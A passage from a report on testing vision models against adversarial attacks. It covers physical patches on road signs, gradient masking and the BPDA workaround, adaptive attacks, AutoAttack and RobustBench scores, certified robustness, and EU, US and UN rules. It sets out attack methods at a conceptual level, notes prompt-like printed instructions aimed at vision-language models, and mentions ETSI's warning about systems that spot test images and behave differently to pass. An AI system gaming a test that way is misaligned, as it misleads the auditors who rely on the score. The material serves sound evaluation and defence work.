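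The usual shortcut is to stretch a flat image of the patch and paste it onto each picture. To compare the two methods, Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs of each. They then predicted the success rate for the same camera positions.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
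|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All photographs | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

AdvScene improves most on the pasted patch at steep angles close to the object, where the pasted patch seemed to succeed in most pictures but the real one almost never worked. The close agreement across all photographs overstates AdvScene's accuracy, because errors in different rows partly cancel out. At 3 metres or more, AdvScene overestimated success by about 15 to 17 percentage points, and the pasted patch was closer to the truth. Yuan and Zhang therefore concentrate on shorter distances in their later experiments. Cars have to recognise signs from much further away,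 so a car maker would still need to check AdvScene against photographs taken at those distances before relying on it.

In tests on 59 scenes centred on single objects and 28 driving scenes, with more than 2,400 pictures per scene, patches that worked in the view they were made for often failed outside a narrow range of positions. In the driving scenes, this range also depended on the viewing direction and the model. Expectation over transformation widened the range, while the penalties for printability and smoothness mainly affected how the patch looked.

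AdvScene also corrects for mistakes that the model makes without a patch. Its "attack gain" is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it under the same conditions. If a detector misses 30% of distant signs without a patch and 40% with one, the attack gain is 10 percentage points.

Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *ALLUDE*, make a similar case about driving simulators. Researchers often render a scene with a plain placeholder and then paste the attack pattern over the placeholder. An error of a few pixels can change the pattern from one frame to the next, and the pasted pattern does not respond properly to the scene's lighting. *ALLUDE* instead renders the pattern as part of the scene. Three existing car camouflages all became less effective when tested this way in varied weather and with a moving camera. In 14 of 100 other test configurations, the detector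 missed the object even without an attack. A tester who did not check for this would have counted those misses as successful attacks. All of these results come from simulation.

### What researchers have not yet tested

Memory should make appearing attacks easier, but Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars. For SIB, they estimate that a fake sign would succeed over a whole approach 87.6% of the time with white-box access and 64.2% by transfer, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for hiding a sign. These estimates come from research models and the formula for independent moments, so they may be too high for fake signs and too low for hidden ones. An earlier paper tried fake signs on one Tesla model, but there is no comparable test on several cars. The low success rate of 6.67% for hiding attacks is therefore weak evidence about appearing attacks.

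The car tests also checked only what the dashboard displayed. A stop sign missing from the display could mislead a driver who relies on it, but the tests do not show whether a car that reacts to signs automatically would drive through a junction. Some cars may also take speed limits from a map, which might correct the display on a public road. It could not have done so in these tests, because the signs on the car park roof were not on any map.

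Research on newer designs is further from commercial products. Nobody has published a success rate for printed instructions on a commercial vehicle that uses a vision-language model. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and newer models might be better at either ignoring a stranger's sign or reading it. The evidence on depth estimation is closer to real use because Rampazzi's team saw the error on a full-sized vehicle. It is unclear how often another kind of distance sensor, such as radar or a laser scanner, would correct that error.

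## How far a robustness score can be trusted

Stickers that hid traffic signs from research models about half the time had an overall success rate below 7% on production cars, so the published rates greatly overstated the risk to those cars. Scores for defences tend to understate the risk. Researchers report that a defended model resists attack, and someone else later breaks it with a better attack. Understating the risk is the more dangerous error for a company deciding whether to release a product, because it makes a weak model look safe.

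Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed. Goodfellow and Papernot point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that a tester who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n exist, but a security decision requires confidence that there are at most n.

### Gradient masking

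Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs a gradient that points towards a higher loss. Some defences make the gradient zero, random or misleading, which researchers call gradient masking. The attack then fails and the tester records a high robust accuracy, even though the adversarial examples still exist and an attacker can find them with a different search method.

Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the picture to the classifier. If an attacker raises a value from 100 to 101, it still rounds to 96 and the output does not change. The gradient is therefore zero at 100 and at almost every other value, so PGD never leaves its starting point. But a budget of 8/255 allows the attacker to raise the value from 100 to 108, which rounds to 112, so the classifier receives a change of 16, twice the budget.

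An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it by running the picture through the whole defence as usual, but computing the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but usually accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced this technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and called it "backward pass differentiable approximation", or BPDA. Against defences that alter the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, the same method used to make a printed patch work from different viewing angles. Other defences process the picture in so many rounds that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. For these, they used BPDA or rewrote the problem so that the attack could skip the long calculation.

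They then retested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. The inventors had claimed white-box robustness for all nine but had not proved it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the limits the inventors had set. The original and retested accuracies for four of the seven are as follows.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy originally reported under attack | Accuracy on retesting |
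|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse coding of pixel values | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the picture | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the picture with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The inventors of random resizing had considered a stronger attack, which would optimise over many more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack. In the second row, adding coarse coding to adversarial training made the result worse. The network of Mądry and colleagues, adversarially trained without the coding, was about 47% accurate in the same study. The inventors of the coding had trained their network against a weak attack, and it had not learned to resist a strong one.

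Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for the two remaining defences, which both used adversarial training. The score that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 has held up especially well. It was 45.8%, and RobustBench now lists a network from their paper at 44.04%.

A tester can look for signs of gradient masking without knowing how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues list five:

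- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

None of these should happen if the white-box attack is working properly. The second sign had already appeared in the inventors' tests of the coarse coding defence, where a transfer attack reduced accuracy to 67% while their white-box attack left it at 80%.

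Many researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case, particularly among defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had given the same warning. The list is therefore useful for finding bad tests, but a test that shows none of the signs may still be flawed.

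### What adaptive attacks did to later defences

After 2018, researchers took the criticism seriously. Almost none of the defences published in 2017 came with an adaptive attack, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 recent defences from three major conferences to see whether the better testing had worked. Their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13, and most of the defences added no robustness. They contacted every team before publishing, and all but one replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

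The original tests had failed because some teams reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own, and others maximised a loss that did not correspond to success. Suppose a defence combines a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, and the attacker has to fool both. If the loss adds a score for each, a picture that scores 10 on the classifier and −2 on the detector gets a higher total than one that scores 1 on both, even though the detector rejects the first picture and the second would have succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' inventors had tried.

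*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. That is no longer entirely true, since language-model agents broke more than a third of a set of published defences in 2025. A company with a new defence can now cheaply have an agent attack it as a first retest, though an agent's failure is no better evidence of robustness than any other failed attack.

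No later defence has ended this cycle. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues judged that none combined a proof, practical robustness and the ability to scale to large deployed models.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time, and two experts may get different results. AutoAttack is a compromise, a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without choosing settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square regions at random and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. It doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking makes the others fail.

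An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining attacks this way can lower the measured accuracy even when they are equally strong. If one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 21 to 60, each alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, but together they leave 40%.

The RobustBench leaderboard tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. It excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because a fixed set of attacks is unreliable on them. It also publishes a lower score for a model when someone finds a better attack. These were the best results in 2026. The first two come from April copies of the leaderboard, and the others from Bunzel's July comparison.

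| Data set | Budget | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Overall length (L2) 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The scores in the last two rows are probably too high. Both models use MeanSparse, an addition to an adversarially trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal values. Under AutoAttack alone, a MeanSparse model also has the highest score for the first row, 75.28%. An attack that used BPDA to get past the addition reduced that score to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the original model without MeanSparse. The same method lowered the scores of two other MeanSparse models by 3.1 and 2.5 points. Bunzel's figures come from AutoAttack alone.

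The ImageNet row may also understate what is possible. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a much larger model trained on a huge collection of web images, which was not among the models Bunzel took from the leaderboard.

Retesting lowers the scores of some kinds of defence more than others. For several ordinary adversarially trained networks near the top of the CIFAR-10 list, an additional attack lowered the score by at most 0.02 points. The score of a network with an unusual component based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers transferred perturbations from the network it was built on. The score of a network that keeps only the largest values in each layer fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack. Four other published defences score below 2% under AutoAttack alone.

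A developer can give an AutoAttack score considerable weight if the model is an ordinary network with adversarial training, but very little if its robustness depends on a new component. In either case, the score applies only to the stated perturbation budget.

### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given limit changes the model's answer. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. RobustBench lists both figures for a small CIFAR-10 network, for a perturbation limit of 8/255. The network is 32.64% accurate under AutoAttack and the proof covers 32.24% of images, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures. The tradeoff is that the network labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

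Most methods of proof work only on small networks or particular designs. Randomised smoothing works on a classifier of any size, because it treats the classifier as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the picture, run the classifier on each copy and return the most common label. If the top label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has a probability of at most p_B, no perturbation with an overall length below

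R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, as in the formula that Ford and colleagues used to predict the distance to the nearest error. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58.

The proof bounds the damage that a shift of length d can do. With two labels, the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The shift lowers that classifier's probability for the top label from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and it does less damage to any other classifier. The top label's probability therefore stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is the radius given above when p_B = 1 − p_A. This makes Ford's formula, an approximation for ordinary networks, a guarantee for the smoothed classifier.

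On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that was 67% accurate on clean images. The certified share was 37% at a radius of 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel value by 255 steps or a thousand values by 8 steps each. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard image, changes each by only a third of a step. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has a length of about 12.2, far beyond these radii. Zhang and colleagues also note that certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations people cannot see.

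### Whether a certificate means security

*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that such guarantees are not ready for real products. One reason is that a certificate covers the model's answer whether or not it is right. Suppose a picture of a cat lies 0.3 from a flat boundary between "cat" and "dog". An attacker who moves the picture 0.6 straight towards the boundary leaves it 0.3 from the boundary on the "dog" side. The smoothed classifier then labels it "dog" and can certify that label with a radius of up to 0.3. The original certificate is still correct, because the attacker moved the picture beyond its radius, but a user who sees only the altered picture cannot know that this happened.

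The certificate also covers only one way of measuring the size of a perturbation, so it usually offers no protection against a pasted logo or inverted colours. The position paper adds that companies lack clear criteria for comparing certification schemes, and that users who hear the word "guaranteed" may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can achieve an arbitrarily high score on the field's standard measure, the average certified radius. A classifier that always answers "cat" gives the same label to every noisy copy of an image, so its certified radius on real cats grows with the amount of noise, and a large enough radius on cats outweighs the zeros on all other images. The researchers also found that training methods that raised the average made models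 less robust on difficult images.

Supporters of certification can reply that attack-based scores are just as limited to one measure of perturbation size and offer no guarantee. A valid certificate holds against every future attack within its radius, while a better attack may lower an AutoAttack score. Goodfellow and Papernot argued for verification on these grounds and expected it to matter more as defences improved and simple tests stopped finding failures. The position paper asks researchers to fix the gaps rather than abandon certificates.

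The mathematics behind a robustness certificate is sound, but the certificate does not help much in deciding whether to release a product today. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 rules out a small set of attacks, and the transfer attacks that misled commercial models used perturbations many times larger. A developer can use the certificate as evidence about those small changes, but still has to test everything beyond them.

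### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent trials and the model passes all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The shortcut 3/n, used above for emoji, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a service that checks a million similar pictures a day would make 3,000 errors daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

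These trials must be independent. If the tester made 50 edits to each of 20 pictures, and each picture resists either all of its edits or none, there were only 20 independent trials. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. The calculation also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the tested ones, which is false when an attacker selects pictures because they fail.

Repeated attempts matter as much as the size of the test. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts if the attempts are independent, but attempts on the same picture rarely are. If the attack always works on 5% of pictures and never on the rest, the chance of success is still 5% after 20 attempts on the same picture. If it never works on half of the pictures and works in 10% of independent attempts on the other half, the single-attempt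 rate is also 5%, but the 20-attempt rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or 44%. A tester can find out which case applies by making 20 attempts on each picture and reporting the success rates for one attempt and for 20.

Together, the two calculations show that a test with no failures gives only limited evidence about a persistent attacker. A run of 1,000 passes cannot exclude a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test of that size therefore gives little reassurance to a service that allows unlimited attempts, but a service that stops attackers after five attempts would have a risk of at most about 1.5%.

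Certificates from randomised smoothing have the same statistical limit, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that p_A is above 0.997. At σ = 0.25, this gives a radius of 0.69. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computing and raises the radius only to about 1.0.

### How the set-up changes the score

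The choice of images can matter more than the choice of model. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of small picture, but the best robust accuracy at 8/255 is 73.71% with ten categories and 42.66% with a hundred. Leaving out images that the model misclassified before the attack also raises the score. The 32.8% for random resizing left them out. For a network with a clean accuracy of 78%, that would be 25.6% of all images. Small samples add chance variation. For a robust accuracy near 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 images, 3 with 1,000 and 1 with 10,000.

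The perturbation budget has an equally large effect. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a standard form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. A supplier could truthfully advertise 46.95% to a customer whose attackers use a budget of 16/255.

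A robustness score also depends on the rule for how similar the altered image must be to the original. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.28% when the perturbation's overall length is limited to 0.5, and more than 13 points lower when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255. Models trained for one limit often do poorly under another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models under several such limits and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. For visible edits, the limit set on a similarity score affects the result in the same way, as in the tests on moderation services.

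Finally, testers have to decide what counts as a success. On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues required the attack to produce a specific wrong label, chosen at random, because confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman may not matter. Defences that make random choices can give the same picture different answers, so testers must also decide how often the attack has to succeed. If a picture gets the wrong label half the time, an attack given ten tries will almost certainly succeed at least once, but has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding every time. Athalye and colleagues also applied the stricter rule of ten wrong answers out of ten, and the random resizing defence still had an accuracy of 0%. For vision-language models, it matters just as much how closely the answer must match the attacker's target. A stricter threshold more than halved one attack's success rate on GPT-5.

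### What a report has to state

Athalye and colleagues recommend claims that somebody else could refute. Their example is an accuracy of 90% when no pixel value changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full white-box access. A buyer or auditor who has to decide whether to rely on a score needs somewhat more detail:

- **System:** the exact version, and whether the tester attacked the bare model or the whole product, with its filters and preprocessing.
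- **Attacker:** the goal, what the attacker knows about the design, weights, training data and random choices, and how many queries the attacker can make and what they return.
- **Permitted changes:** the budget and how the tester measured it, or for visible edits, the similarity limit and whether people still recognised the pictures.
- **Attacks:** the software, number of steps and restarts, and who designed an adaptive attack for this defence, if anyone did.
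- **Images:** where they came from, how many there were, how the tester chose them and which ones the tester left out.
- **Success:** the exact rule, the number of attempts per picture and how the tester combined them.
- **Results:** accuracy on clean images, the failure rate without an attack and a margin of error that allows for repeated trials on the same picture.

The tester should also keep the altered images and, where possible, release the code and the model. A reader who doubts a high score can then try a stronger attack, and the developer can retest on the saved images after each update.

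## What laws and standards require of vision systems

Suppliers who publish that much detail today mostly do so by choice. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require the makers of some vision systems to protect those systems against adversarial examples, but it sets no minimum robustness score. The main US and UN rules on medical and vehicle software require security work but don't mention adversarial images, which appear only in non-binding guidance.

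Companies must comply with laws, but technical reports and guidance are voluntary. European standards are also voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal has cited one, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement.

### The duty in the AI Act

Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Their protection must include, "where appropriate", measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", known as adversarial examples or model evasion.

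This wording depends on the attacker's purpose, not the size of the change, so it covers a pasted logo as well as a perturbation of 8/255. Accidental changes come under another paragraph, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. A greyscale photograph could fall under either paragraph, depending on whether somebody removed the colour to mislead the system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) likewise distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial robustness.

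According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test a high-risk system before its release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. For example, a provider might decide that an attack must succeed on fewer than 1% of pictures, with 95% confidence. About 300 independent trials without a successful attack would meet that threshold. But neither article specifies the 1%, the attack or the perturbation budget. A provider who thinks adversarial attacks are irrelevant to the product could leave them out of the tests, but would have to defend that decision if an authority questioned it.

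Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act require the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. They do not list the details a reader needs to interpret a robustness figure, such as the attack and its settings.

### Which vision systems are high-risk

The Act's Annex III lists systems that are high-risk because of their use. Statewatch's *Annex I* reprints the relevant entries, which include remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, and safety components used in managing road traffic. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives the example of software that searches media archives for the faces of chosen public figures.

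The biometric entry in Annex III excludes systems that only verify a person's claimed identity, so it does not cover face unlock on phones or identity checks on bank customers. The annex also does not list the moderation of uploaded pictures. Much of the evidence on attacks against commercial services therefore concerns products that Article 15 does not cover.

Other systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. If EU product law requires an outside body to assess a product, an AI system that is that product, or a safety component of it, is usually high-risk. This includes much medical software. A camera that only checks phone cases for scratches would not qualify, because its failure would not endanger anyone.

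Article 55 of the EU AI Act places separate duties on providers of the largest general-purpose models. They must carry out adversarial testing to find and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms. The article does not specifically require them to test whether an altered photograph makes the model name the wrong person.

### The new dates

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures.

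Many systems will be exempt for longer, because a company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A face-recognition camera that first goes on sale in November 2027 could remain on the market for years without any test under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

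Whether a provider can assess its own system depends on the type of system. For medical devices and similar products, the assessment follows existing product law and often involves a notified body, which is an organisation that a government has authorised to check products. The provider of a biometric system can do without a notified body only if it applies harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, in full. Providers of the other systems in Annex III assess their own systems.

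A company can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on connected products, but only to the extent that its declaration under that law covers what Article 15 requires.

### The unfinished European standard

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing the standards that should turn these general duties into detailed requirements. The work has taken longer than planned, and in 2024 the Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that the committees had found it hard to agree on what the standards should cover. Hallensleben (2025), who chaired the joint AI committee, expected most drafts to go out for public comment from the third quarter of 2025. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), followed in May 2026. Its catalogue entry lists a publication date of 12 January 2027,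 less than eleven months before the first duties begin.

The draft's clause on adversarial testing covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the test and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Another clause, on acceptance criteria, is less than a page long and applies to every kind of high-risk AI, so it is unlikely to contain numerical limits for image classifiers. CEN-CENELEC allows providers to replace techniques that are not reasonably attainable with other measures if they justify the change in the technical documentation.

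The definitions could affect which attacks a provider tests for. In the draft, an adversarial example contains a "small perturbation", which would exclude inverted colours and perhaps a large logo. The broader term "model evasion" covers any attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider who read only the first definition might test computed noise and skip the simple edits that got past moderation services.

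### What NIST and ETSI offer a tester

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, is voluntary and gives no test procedure or pass mark. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and by the stage of the system's life when they happen, and it describes defences and their limits. Testers can use it to write a threat model in terms other specialists will understand and to check that their test plan has not missed a whole class of attack.

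ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), also known as TR 104 066, is closer to a manual. ETSI is a European standards body, but this is a technical report with no binding force. It lists 20 attack techniques and rates them on computing efficiency, on query efficiency and on quality, which means how close the altered input stays to the original. These are six of them:

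| Technique | Access to the model | Computing efficiency | Query efficiency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | White-box | High | High | Low |
| Projected gradient descent | White-box | Low | High | Medium |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | White-box | Low | Low | Very high |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary attack | White-box | High | Medium | Very high |
| Square Attack | Black-box | Medium | Low | Medium |
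| Rotation and translation | Black-box | High | Low | High |

The ratings are only a rough guide. ETSI rates Square Attack's query efficiency as low in its table but describes the attack as having "high query efficiency" in the text. The catalogue is also weighted towards computed perturbations. It includes rotating and shifting a picture, but not logos, written words, inverted colours or printed patches.

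ETSI also describes ways to measure how thorough a test has been. One is neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold during the test. Programmers similarly measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. But a test can activate every unit without including a strong attack, and ETSI warns testers not to rely on coverage alone. It suggests stopping when a measure of robustness reaches a goal set before testing, and leaves the choice of goal to the tester.

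ETSI's report covers only the machine-learning component, although ETSI recognises that the finished system also needs testing. A tester who followed the report could measure how often a sticker hides a sign from a detector and still not learn whether the car's system would keep the sign in memory after detecting it.

ETSI has also published EN 304 223, a standard with broader security requirements for AI. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* says the standard requires developers to test a system's security before release and expects operators to test again before deployment, including under adversarial conditions. HackerOne sells security testing, so it has an interest in a strict reading of the standard.

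### Medical imaging software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of connected devices to show that they have processes that give "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity. The section does not mention adversarial examples, but draft FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, names model evasion, in which someone alters an input to cause a wrong classification. FDA guidance normally contains recommendations rather than legal requirements.

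The FDA's 2023 cybersecurity guidance recommends penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs. Fuzzing finds crashes well, but its random changes are a poor substitute for an adversarial attack on a classifier, so a scanner's software could pass a fuzz test and still mislabel a slightly perturbed image. Manufacturers run the tests or hire outside specialists, and FDA staff judge the evidence without a fixed robustness score.

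In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act will apply to medical imaging software that a notified body must assess, and the assessment will cover compliance with it. This could still change, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product laws already give equal protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements there.

### Automated vehicles

Article 15 of the AI Act does not directly apply to cars because of where vehicle law appears in the Act's product list, although future vehicle rules are supposed to include corresponding requirements. The law may therefore directly require camera systems that control traffic signals to resist adversarial examples before it requires this of cars.

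UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, is binding in the EU and other places that apply it. Its list of threats mainly covers communications, software updates, and a vehicle's data and code, and does not mention adversarial images. Manufacturers must test their security measures before a vehicle type is approved. The approval authority or its technical service then tests a sample of those measures. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires driving tests, such as avoiding a stationary car or a pedestrian in the lane, but none of them involves a manipulated sign.

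US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. In its 2022 cybersecurity guidance, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration advises manufacturers to consider modified road signs and attacks that cause machine-learning false positives. These threats are closer to the attacks researchers study than those on the UN's list are, but the guidance is voluntary.

Two international standards address different causes of vision errors in vehicles, which could leave gaps in testing. ISO 21448 covers hazards from the limits of a vehicle's sensors and software, such as failing to recognise a dirty sign, but excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity and describes a process for finding and rating threats, but does not prescribe an adversarial test for cameras. A sticker on a sign can cause the same error as dirt, so a manufacturer with separate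 safety and security teams has to make sure one of them tests for stickers.

| Rule or guidance | Adversarial inputs named | Test required | Who tests | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adversarial examples, model evasion | Yes, but adversarial tests only where appropriate | Provider, in some cases also a notified body | Thresholds the provider sets in advance |
| NIST taxonomy | Many types of evasion attack | No | – | Not specified |
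| ETSI report | 20 techniques | No | Any tester | A goal the tester sets in advance |
| US medical device rules | Model evasion, in draft guidance only | Evidence of security, but no specific adversarial test | Manufacturer or hired specialists | FDA's judgement |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | None for camera images | Yes, of security measures | Manufacturer, then approval authority or technical service | Authority's judgement |
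| US vehicle guidance | Modified signs, false positives | No | Manufacturer | Not specified |

### Whether the law should prescribe the tests

One reason to leave the tests unspecified is that attacks change faster than standards. The European AI committee began work in 2021, and its cybersecurity standard is still a draft. A 2026 transfer attack on commercial models succeeded more than twice as often as a method from 2025. A service could have passed a fixed test based on the older method and been highly vulnerable to the newer one a year later.

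Developers can also prepare for a test they know in advance. Networks trained against the fast gradient sign method sometimes resist only that attack. ETSI warns testers about a more deliberate form of this preparation, in which a system recognises the test images and changes its behaviour to pass.

Products also differ, and no single perturbation budget suits both a road sign and an uploaded photograph. Regulators may not know enough to choose a budget. While the AI Act was still a draft, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that standards bodies seemed concerned that little was known about how to apply existing techniques against threats from AI.

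Open rules, however, let a provider choose an easy test. The CIFAR-10 network whose measured accuracy fell from 56.1% to 45.8% under a stronger attack would pass a 50% accuracy threshold if its provider chose the weaker attack. An assessor who checks only that the paperwork exists would not notice. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist, for instance, includes yes-or-no items on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. Such a checklist helps find providers who did no testing, but an assessor can learn little from a "yes" about how strong the attack was.

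The case for leaving legal requirements open is convincing against a permanent list of attacks or one pass mark for all products, but much weaker against rules on test methods. Regulators could require an adaptive attack, a test of the whole product and a full account of the test settings without deciding which attack will be strongest next year. They could also set minimum tests for a narrow product type, as the UN does for lane keeping, and update them regularly. The EU could begin without amending the AI Act, because Article 15 already requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for robustness.

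## What pre-deployment tests and audits should cover

The law mostly lets companies choose which attacks to test against and what counts as a pass, so each company has to draw up its own list of tests. The list depends on whether the aim is to withstand the strongest attack, simulate real attackers or check what the model has learned. A tester who starts from a threat model can usually tell which aim suits the product.

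### From a threat model to a list of tests

The tester should first ask who gains from a wrong answer. If nobody does, the tests can leave out attacks but should still cover accidental changes to the input. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) recommends that threat models for vision systems also include noisy or distorted inputs and pictures unlike the training data. If somebody does gain, the tester should also ask how much, because a fraudster who earns thousands from one success can afford to hire a specialist.

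Testers should next establish what the attacker can change, which may be a whole image file, one area of a web page or only the scene in front of a camera. An attacker who can copy the model out of a phone app also has white-box access.

How visible the change can be depends on whether a person looks at the picture and whether that person wants the attack to succeed. The tester limits the edits accordingly and asks a few people to confirm that the edited pictures still mean the same thing.

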